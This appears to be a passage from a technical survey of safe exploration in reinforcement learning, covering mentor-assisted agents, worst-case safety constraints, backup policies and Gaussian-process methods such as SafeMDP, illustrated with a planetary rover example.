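Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so no agent that anyone could run meets the theorem's premise. The theorem therefore shows that asymptotic optimality is a bad goal, but it does not predict what any particular robot will do. It also sets no limit on when the agent must explore, so a strongly optimal agent might first try the ledge long after its mission is over.

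The word "incapacitated" is also stronger than its definition. If operators fence off every slope and ledge, the rover's destruction becomes inaccessible and the rover counts as incapacitated, though it has lost only the ability to wreck itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose most of its abilities to lose every means of destroying itself. That seems right for an agent that acts freely in the world, but much less so for a machine that does one job in an environment prepared for it.

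In the LessWrong discussion *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one commenter further objects that the class of all computable environments includes universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that a person who knows they will not change can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replies that a person can only be pretty sure of this, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Cohen thus defends the two-worlds argument but concedes that, under realistic uncertainty, an agent faces a trade-off it can weigh rather than the theorem's certain ruin.

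Wei Dai asks why the lesson is not to replace asymptotic optimality with Bayesian optimality, the rule of maximizing expected reward under one's current beliefs. A Bayesian agent can decide that further exploration is not worth it. In an example from Cohen, Catt and Hutter, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try would then have an expected value below 0.46, so the agent sticks with the first action. If the second action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 150, the agent will never find out.

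Cohen agrees that the Bayesian agent does better, but answers that how much it explores depends entirely on its prior beliefs. Almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so Bayesian optimality doesn't guarantee the right balance between learning and safety. The rover's operators likewise send it onto the slope if they put the chance of loose ground at 2%, but not if they put it at 20%.

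Many agents also don't need to learn everything. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he leapt from somewhere high enough. He never tested this, and although it bothered him that he could never settle the question, most people will feel that he lost very little.

### How much a safety constraint requires

In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) work out exactly how much an agent must know to keep a given controller safe. The controller proposes an action in each state, and a safety filter replaces it with the nearest action that the filter classifies as safe. An action is unsafe if it leads to a state from which failure is unavoidable, even if the failure comes later.

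Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 10 but only speeds up to 6 are safe. The filter should choose 6, the closest safe speed. It must therefore count 6 as safe and rule out every speed above 6 and up to 14, since these are at least as close to 10 as 6 is. It can wrongly count 15 as safe and still choose correctly, because 6 is closer to 10. Massiani and colleagues use the term "critical set" for the unsafe actions that the filter has to rule out. They prove that a filter which counts the best safe action as safe chooses correctly if and only if it rules out the whole critical set.

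The agent can learn this critical set just by following the filtered controller, which leads it to the actions that matter. After 20 episodes and 196 samples in a simulation of a hovering vehicle with one state variable and one control input, the agent's filter still excluded 43% of the safe combinations of state and action. However, the actions the agent chose differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2% of the control range. When the controller instead proposed random actions, the critical set grew to include every action that made failure unavoidable from a state that was still safe, and the agent had to learn almost the whole boundary.

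The result narrows what an agent must learn, but it doesn't change how the agent learns it. In the first simulation, the agent found the edge of the critical set by crossing it, and the vehicle failed four times during training, the last time in episode 15.

### Information that separates the worlds

To avoid such failures, the agent needs some evidence about an action before taking it. This evidence can come from similar actions, built-in knowledge, warning signs or a mentor.

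If similar actions have similar risks, the results of tried actions limit how risky an untried one can be. Suppose a 10-degree slope has a 0.1% chance of a slide, and this chance rises by at most 0.2 percentage points per degree. The chance on a 12-degree slope is then at most 0.5%, even if the rover has never driven on one. On a 30-degree slope the limit is 4.1%, which may be too high to be useful. Several exploration algorithms extend a safe region step by step in this way. In Liaw and Plaut's two worlds, the inputs are so far from anything familiar that similarity rules out neither world.

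Knowledge built in beforehand can range from a complete list of forbidden actions to only a bound on harm. Liaw and Plaut note that many methods with a safe fallback rely on two numbers: the most harm a single step can do, and the margin by which the fallback stays within the limit. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1 per day, a trusted policy costs 0.05, and no day can cost more than 1. The agent can then try something completely unknown with a probability of about 5.3% each day and stay within the limit. But if a cost of 1 represents wrecking the rover, one of those tries may still wreck it.

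Warning signs are milder events that tend to come before the fatal one. Suppose the rover's wheels slip on loose ground in 90% of cases while it can still reverse, and never slip on firm ground. A rover that edges onto the slope and retreats at the first slip has a 10% chance of being destroyed if the ground is loose, and can explore the whole slope if the ground is firm. This strategy requires prior knowledge that slipping comes before sliding and that the rover will have time to reverse.

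Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more careful with food after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Their model leaves out learning from such mistakes, which they name as a topic for future work. Liaw and Plaut later addressed part of this with an agent that commits only near familiar inputs, where mistakes are bad but not catastrophic, and stops committing wherever the results show that it does harm.

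### How Mentee decides when to defer

A mentor can explore on the agent's behalf. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an idealized agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. It either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or lets the mentor act.

Mentee holds beliefs about two things, the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for the next $m$ steps. The measure is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of its later beliefs from its present ones. Mentee then defers with probability

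$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,I_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $I_{m,k}$ is the information that it expected $k$ steps ago to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ sets how readily it defers. (At the very start, $k$ cannot exceed the number of steps already taken.) The weights add up to 1, so $\beta$ is a proper probability. Mentee considers every length $m$ because some facts come to light only after a long series of actions. By including earlier estimates, it makes it likelier that a period of mentoring, once begun, will last long enough to be useful.

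If Mentee's prior beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and discounting limits how far ahead it looks, then with probability 1 its chance of deferring goes to zero, and in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, but it would gain an infinite amount if $\beta$ stayed above some positive level on infinitely many steps. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what following the mentor would earn, and it deviates only when it expects to do at least as well.

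Cohen, Catt and Hutter claim only that the exploration is safe, and only as safe as the mentor. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalize badly and destroy itself. The second guarantee does not rule this out, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, and a mentor who took over after Mentee had been destroyed would do no better.

The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The test was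 small, and the mentor had the very knowledge that the other agents lacked, but it shows that a mentor who is bad at the task can still be useful.

### Delegation and asking for help

Kosoy obtained a stronger guarantee under narrower conditions. Regret is measured against the best policy from the start, so it includes the loss from falling into a trap. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state it has at least a small probability of taking an optimal action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor.

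1. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and plans to follow the best policy under it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent acts.
3. If not, it normally delegates the step to the advisor and observes what happens.
4. It updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

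The check protects the agent because a sane advisor never enters a trap. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action that passes the check is one the advisor might take, so it is safe. The remaining danger is that the agent drops the true hypothesis by mistake, and the bounds allow for this.

If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations about tenfold. The average regret per step therefore shrinks, and the agent delegates a smaller share of its steps. Unlike an agent that only imitates the advisor, it approaches the best possible performance even if the advisor rarely acts optimally. However, Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and a robot in the real world almost never sees exactly the same state twice.

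*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations. In each round, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's product of these probabilities over all $T$ rounds should be nearly as high as the mentor's. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. As $T$ grows, the total extra risk, not just the average per round, should go to zero while the agent asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds.

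They first prove that this is impossible in general, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has two possible answers, and the right one is chosen at random. Each wrong answer adds, on average, a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. If an agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and can only guess in those. It makes at least about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is at most roughly 1 in 77,000.

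Two further conditions make the goal achievable. One is a form of similarity that they call local generalization. If $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any other situation $x'$

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

In other words, advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The second condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when no catastrophe is possible. The random sections fail this condition because every combination of right answers is allowed.

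The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and keeps mistakes rare by lowering the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor a question. To keep each mistake small, it also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

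In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, and each one's later states depend on its own actions. A single deviation from the mentor can lose at most the remaining reward, which is no more than $T$. If the total chance of harmful deviations goes to zero as $T$ grows, so does the regret divided by $T$.

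The convergence is slow. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. To halve the guaranteed rate at which it asks questions, the agent needs about 16 times as many steps when $n$ is 1, and about 4 million times as many when $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has built. They expect starting with a set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

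All of these methods leave the hardest knowledge to the mentor, who must know which slopes are loose or at least reliably avoid them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, but this offers little protection if the mentor is reckless. They suggest that it may be better not to build an application for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

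## Methods that apply the worst case to safety and optimism to learning

An agent without a mentor needs another way to decide which trials it can risk. Several research groups give it two separate rules. A pessimistic test decides which plans the agent may use. A second rule then picks the plan that promises the most reward or information among those that pass. If $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the agent's uncertainty set at time $t$, the agent solves

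$$\max_\pi \; J_t(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_t} \Pr_{\pi,p}(\text{harm}) \le \delta.$$

The objective $J_t$ may be the expected return, the return in the most favourable model or the amount the agent expects to learn. It does not have to account for harm, because the constraint limits it. As data arrive, the uncertainty set shrinks and more plans satisfy the constraint.

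As before, if firm and loose ground are separate models, such a limit rules out driving straight onto the slope. The rover therefore measures first in version B, with an expected return of 26.64, and stays on the road in version A.

An optimistic objective leads to the same plans. An R-MAX rover subject to this test values the measurement at 27, the total it would earn on firm ground, so it measures even if its operators think firm ground is very unlikely. If the ground is not firm, the rover loses one point.

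The safety test is the difficult part of these methods, because the agent needs an uncertainty set that contains the truth and a computationally feasible way to check plans against that set.

### A backup policy for a gas turbine

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind for industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They call a transition "fatal" if its reward is below a chosen threshold. A state is "supercritical" if no policy starting there can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition. It is "critical" if such a policy exists but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.

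Their test problem, a simplified gas turbine, shows why an agent cannot judge safety by its current reward. More fuel produces more power, but at high fuel levels the combustion chamber starts to hum, which can damage the turbine. Fuel ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5.

With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.2, far above the fatal threshold of −1, but the agent can no longer save the turbine. Even if it cuts the fuel at every step, the humming grows almost ninefold in six steps, and the sixth reward is about −1.65.

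The method's two main components are a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy leads the system back to a familiar, safe area. A plant's existing controller can serve as the backup policy if it is safe. The safety function uses the data so far to estimate the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. The agent explores only actions for which this estimate is above the threshold, and it tries all the apparently safe actions near its starting state before moving farther out.

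If a plant has no suitable controller, the agent can learn a backup policy from recorded data with the rule

$$Q(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\Big\{ R(s,a,s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big\}.$$

This is a worst-case criterion like Heger's, except that it uses the lowest single reward in a run instead of the total, so later gains cannot make up for a harmful step.

In two simulated experiments, Hans and colleagues observed no fatal transitions. Policies computed from the collected data earned rewards of between 1.132 and 1.166 per step, and the best possible average was 1.166. The first experiment used a ready-made controller as the backup policy. In the second, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. The learned policy was less safe, so the agent rejected more actions and explored a smaller area.

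The safety function is a curve fitted to data and includes no margin for error. Moldovan and Abbeel object that the method cannot guarantee safety because it relies on the agent's best estimate and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. Hans and colleagues themselves named error estimation as an open problem.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel base their test on the agent's whole belief about the environment. Imagine that the operators may recall the agent at any step, with a small fixed probability each time. An outbound policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level $c$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

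$$E_{p \sim \beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_{p}\big(\text{the agent gets home} \mid \pi_o \text{ until the recall, then } \pi_r\big)\Big] \ge c,$$

where $\beta$ is the agent's belief about which model is true. (Moldovan and Abbeel write δ for the level $c$.)

This condition averages over models instead of taking the worst one. At a level of 98%, it would let the rover in version A onto the slope, since the operators think there is a 98% chance that the ground is firm, but at 99% it would not. Like a fixed penalty, the condition protects the rover only if the operators' probabilities are about right.

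Simpler definitions of safety than this one fail. One alternative is to list the safe actions and forbid the rest. But if a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing each time the rover crosses it, a hundred crossings would probably destroy the rover, so whether crossing is safe depends on how often the rover does it. Another alternative is to require that a way home exists in every model. Suppose the rover is in a crater with two ramps, and in every model one ramp is firm and the other will collapse under the rover, but the models differ on which is firm. Every model contains a way home, but neither ramp works in all of them. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that works across the models. A third alternative, checking safety in the averaged model, fails in the example of the gate that either always opens or never does.

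Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. They build a way home with one stage per clause and, in each stage, one stepping stone per alternative. A stone lets the agent through only if its alternative is true, and the same variable can control stones in several stages. The agent considers every combination of true and false equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when some combination satisfies every clause, so an agent that could always tell whether it had a chance could also solve 3SAT.

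### A test the agent can compute

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. They use the averaged model but subtract a penalty for each transition whose probability the agent does not know:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} E_{p\sim\beta}\Big[\min\big(0,\; p(s' \mid s,a) - \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ under the agent's belief. The penalty is zero if all models agree and negative otherwise. They prove that the chance of getting home calculated in this way is never higher than the true average chance.

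The gate shows how the penalty works. Suppose the rover believes with probability $q$ that the gate always opens, and otherwise that it never does. Its true chance of getting home is $q$. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get through. The penalty for each attempt is $-2q(1-q)$, and the averaged model predicts $1/q$ attempts on average. The calculated chance is therefore

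$$1 - \frac{2q(1-q)}{q} = 2q - 1.$$

If $q$ is 80%, the result is 60%. The calculation therefore gives a 40% chance of failure, double the actual 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel report an overestimate of the same size from their own experiments.

The agent then repeats the following steps.

1. It updates its belief and takes its current state as home.
2. It finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP, in which getting home is worth 1 and uncertain moves incur the penalty. This gives a cautious estimate of the chance of getting home from every state.
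3. It finds the exploration policy with the highest reward plus exploration bonus among those that keep the estimated chance of return at or above $c$. This is a constrained MDP, which standard methods solve efficiently.
4. It takes one action. If the exploration policy is random, the agent takes the safest of the actions that the policy might choose, because following random policies led to aimless wandering.

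Step 3 can use any exploration method that adds bonuses, such as R-MAX. However, the level applies separately each time the agent plans, so small risks can add up over a long mission.

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method in grids where each square has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. An R-MAX agent soon dropped into a pit it could not climb out of. The agent with the safety constraint uncovered a larger share of the squares.

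The second test simulated a rover on a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in craters. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
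| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

Even the 98% rover learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained rover, which soon got stuck in a crater. Applying the constraint to the averaged model without the penalty worked as badly as having no constraint.

So caution can speed up learning when the alternative is to end the mission early. But the table also shows that more caution can mean less learning. The 70% rover learned nearly five times as much as the 98% rover, and at a level of 100%, safe exploration was not possible.

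### Growing a certified safe set

A different approach starts from a few states the designer knows are safe and certifies others step by step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm for an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state $s$ is safe if its safety value $g(s)$, such as the firmness of the ground, is at least $h$. The agent gets noisy measurements of this value at the states it visits.

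To predict the value elsewhere, SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate $\mu_{t-1}(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(s)$ for every state. The deviation is small near past measurements and large far from them. The agent calculates the interval

$$\mu_{t-1}(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)$$

and intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same state. The lower end of the result is $l_t(s)$ and the upper end is $u_t(s)$.

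SafeMDP also assumes that safety changes gradually, so that $|g(s) - g(s')| \le L\,d(s,s')$, where $d$ is the distance between two states and $L$ is a constant that the designer supplies. A state $s$ passes the safety test if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies

$$l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

Suppose ground is safe if its firmness is at least 1, and the firmness where the rover stands is, with high confidence, at least 1.6. If firmness changes by at most 0.2 per metre, everything within 3 metres counts as safe. If it can change by 2 per metre, only the ground within 30 centimetres does, and a rover that moves in one-metre steps can never leave. Setting $L$ too high therefore stops exploration. Setting it too low is worse, because the rover may classify loose ground as safe.

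Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. The agent finds all states that pass the safety test.
2. From these, it keeps the states it can reach in one step from the previous certified set and from which it can return to that set through states that also passed.
3. It looks for states in the new certified set where a very good measurement, equal to $u_t$, would be enough to certify a further state.
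4. It picks the one with the widest interval, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates its predictions.

The algorithm uses the lower end of the interval to decide where the rover may go and the upper end to decide which measurements might be worth making.

The main theorem promises two things with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent never enters an unsafe state during the whole run, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start with knowledge accurate to within $\varepsilon$. The number of measurements is at most the smallest $t$ for which

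$$\frac{t}{\beta_t \gamma_t} \ge \frac{C\,N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of states that the agent could safely reach, $C$ depends on the noise, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises this bound at least fourfold.

Exploration that is complete in this sense can still miss a lot. If the rover can reach a firm plain only by crossing a strip of loose ground, it will never certify the plain. In version A of the rover example, a rover that stayed on the road for its whole mission would have explored everything the theorem guarantees.

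### What the Mars test of SafeMDP did and did not cover

The SafeMDP experiment used a smaller area at the same Martian site, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. The rover could manage slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe action.

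Removing parts of the algorithm showed what each was for. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. With that check but no limit on slopes, it drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Without step 3, it measured the most uncertain safe places whether or not they could lead anywhere new, so it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

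The theorem does not apply to this experiment, however, because the researchers used much narrower intervals than it requires. It sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, after 100 measurements and with $\delta$ at 5%, each interval would extend about 363 standard deviations to either side of the estimate. The experiment fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which is about 1.4 standard deviations. If the Gaussian process were exactly right, roughly 8% of the true values would lie below the lower end of such an interval. The 5-degree margin in the slope limit gave some extra protection.

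According to *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, this choice aims for safety in each round rather than over all rounds together, and Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments had the same aim. The paper's experiments also required tuning the model's settings to get both safety and good exploration. Operators of a real rover could not tune them by trial and error, because a bad setting could wreck the rover.

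### Fewer restrictions and new assumptions

SafeMDP requires a finite set of states and deterministic transitions that the agent already knows. Work from 2025 and 2026 has removed some of these restrictions. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent learn unknown dynamics in continuous spaces over repeated episodes. Prajapat and colleagues, cited at the start, do the same in a single run, without resets. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random transitions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps SafeMDP's restrictions but greatly reduces the computation.

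| Method | What the designer must supply | What "safe" means | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Safe initial policies, the cost function, limits on how irregular the dynamics are | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | Policies that small, certifiable changes to the initial ones do not lead to |
| Prajapat and colleagues | A safe set, a controller that keeps the system in it, limits on the noise and the dynamics | State and control input within their limits at every step, with high probability | Safe policies that only unsafe ones connect to the known ones |
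| Shinde and colleagues, finite version | Transition probabilities, a safe starting set, a smoothness limit | Safety value within its limit at every step, with high probability | States where a random slip could carry the agent outside the certified states |
| Murali and colleagues | The transition function, safe starting states, a smoothness limit | Safety value within its limit at every step, with high probability | Safe areas with only uncertified ground around them |

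All four methods need a safe starting point and make assumptions about smoothness that the agent cannot fully check from its own data.

### Safe in every episode, on average

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, counts a policy as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit in every plausible model. The algorithm has two phases. In the first, it ignores reward and picks the safe policy that should lead to the parts of the environment where its predictions are most uncertain. The data reduce this uncertainty, so it can count more policies as safe. In the second phase, it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. An agent that sought reward from the start might never expand its set of safe policies enough to include the best one.

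The guarantee covers every episode, not just the final policy, so this is a zero-violation method in the usual technical sense. But the guarantee only limits expected cost, so some episodes may still end in a crash. Murali and colleagues consider a guarantee in expectation insufficient when a single violation can cause damage.

The theorem also allows for very slow learning. The number of episodes after which it guarantees a nearly optimal result grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length raises the number at least 64-fold. This is an upper bound, and the experiments needed far fewer episodes. In two small control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that relied on its average model did incur costs but reached a higher final reward.

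The researchers also tested a version with neural networks on robots that navigate by camera. They say it is impractical to ensure safety with a network whose weights start out random, so they gave every method 200,000 steps of initial training in which safety did not count. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the other methods but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The initial training was less than 5% of all the data, but on a real robot it would include the most dangerous part of training. The researchers suggest that the agent could collect this data under supervision. The supervisor would then be responsible for safety at that stage.

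### Learning the dynamics without resets

An agent that does not know how its system responds has a further problem, because it cannot be sure of reaching the place where it wants to take a measurement. Prajapat and colleagues found a neat way around this. Their agent looks for a policy that meets two conditions:

- In every plausible model, the system stays within its limits and ends in a known safe set.
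- In at least one plausible model, the system passes through a state where the agent is very uncertain about the dynamics.

The agent learns from an optimistic plan whether or not the real system follows the predicted path. If it does, the agent reaches the uncertain state and learns something there. If the system departs from the path by more than small errors could explain, the agent's model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent learns from that.

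Small errors can add up to large ones, however. Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most $e$ at each step, and each step can multiply an existing error by up to $L$. After $h$ steps, the system may be away from its predicted position by

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

The error after ten steps is at most $10e$ if $L$ is 1, but can reach about $113e$ if $L$ is 1.5. The agent has to learn the dynamics far more precisely to reach the same overall accuracy in a system that amplifies errors, and the bound on exploration time grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

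Their theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the system stays within its limits at all times and that exploration ends after a finite time. By then the agent knows enough, to within a chosen tolerance, to use any safe policy it could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, if a drone could fly safely either slowly or very fast but would crash at all speeds in between, an agent that started slowly would never discover fast flight.

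A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only until its cautious estimate of the best return it can already secure is close enough to the best return that any plausible model allows. It always has a safe way back planned, but it saves time by not going back after each measurement.

In simulations of a racing car and of a drone in aerodynamic disturbances, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of an agent that explored the dynamics before pursuing reward. Planning each control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds. These results suggest that safe learning need not be slow when the agent learns only what its task requires. But the simulated agents started with a safe set and a usable prior model, and someone would have to supply both for a real vehicle.

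### Random transitions

On sand or ice, a rover may skid and miss its intended destination. The algorithm of Shinde and colleagues accounts for this, provided that the probabilities of each skid are known, and learns which places are safe. As in SafeMDP, a state must pass a safety test based on a Gaussian process, and the agent must be able to return from it, but the algorithm tests the possibility of return differently.

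1. The agent keeps each state that has an action with some chance of bringing it closer to the certified set and no chance of taking it outside the states that passed the safety test.
2. It repeats the test using only the states that survived, since a skid may end in a state that has just been removed.
3. It stops when no more states drop out.

From any remaining state, the agent will eventually return to the certified set with probability 1, however often it skids. A third test requires that every state the agent might land in on the way to a new target also has a way back.

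Like Heger's worst-outcome criterion, these tests depend only on whether a bad outcome is possible, which here means a skid. A ledge fails whether the rover's chance of sliding onto uncertified ground is one in a million or 50%. The complaint that worst-case rules give too much weight to very rare events therefore applies here too, but only to where the rover may go, not to how it values reward.

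The strict test would not work in the continuous spaces that Shinde and colleagues consider, because they assume bell-shaped noise, which has some tiny probability of carrying a robot anywhere. Their continuous version drops the requirement of a way back. They acknowledge that the robot may then fail to complete its task but say that it remains safe from moment to moment. This may be good enough for a rover that can park, but it is risky for a system like the turbine of Hans and colleagues, which can look safe for several steps after disaster has become unavoidable.

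### Cheaper computation

The computation time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes about eight times as long. This is a serious drawback on a rover with a small onboard computer. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a fixed distance $\lambda$ of each state. A new measurement changes only a few stored sums near where the rover took it, so each update takes the same short time however much data the rover has collected.

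Averaging over nearby states introduces a permanent error, because their values may differ by up to $L\lambda$ and more data cannot remove this difference. With the settings used in a 20 × 20 grid, one measurement determines a state's safety value to within about 0.33. A hundred measurements narrow this to about 0.10, but no number of measurements can bring it below 0.08. The agent will therefore never certify states that are safe by a very small margin.

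In a test on Martian terrain, the new method needed 0.79 seconds of computing time for exploration, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. The new method had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one. The new method's final policy earned an average reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP.

Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. These counts are hard to interpret because the paper describes the terrain as a 40 × 40 grid, which has only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe. The 674 is also low partly by design, because the version of SNO-MDP they used stops expanding its safe set once the best policy appears to lie inside it. The savings in computing time are easier to trust, since they follow from how the two methods store their data.

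The new method takes less computation time than SNO-MDP, but it expands its safe set more conservatively and needs more measurements, as Murali and colleagues concede. For a rover, a few extra seconds of computation may matter less than another week of driving between measurements.

### Caution measured against a baseline

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make a claim that seems to contradict all this evidence of a price. They derive bounds which, they write, show that being conservative does not hinder their algorithms' ability to learn. What they mean by "conservative" concerns reward relative to a trusted baseline policy $\pi_b$. At every time $t$, the policies that the agent has used so far must satisfy

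$$E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, \pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\Big] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, \pi_b\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's reward that the operators are willing to give up. The condition compares expected rewards because even the best policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck.

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, also combines pessimism with optimism. It finds the policy that would collect the most reward under the most favourable plausible model. Then it uses the least favourable plausible model to calculate the least reward it may have collected so far and the least the new policy might add. If the total still satisfies the condition, it tries the new policy. Otherwise it follows the baseline, which builds up a margin of reward that lets it explore later.

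Garcelon and colleagues prove that the regret of CUCRL2 over $T$ steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, as it does for the same algorithm without the condition. Despite this matching growth rate, the agent can still lose a lot of time at the beginning. The bound on the time it spends following the baseline includes a term proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, so lowering $\alpha$ from 10% to 1% makes that term 100 times as large. In a simulated stock-keeping task, CUCRL2 always satisfied the condition, while the unconstrained algorithm often broke it early on but converged faster.

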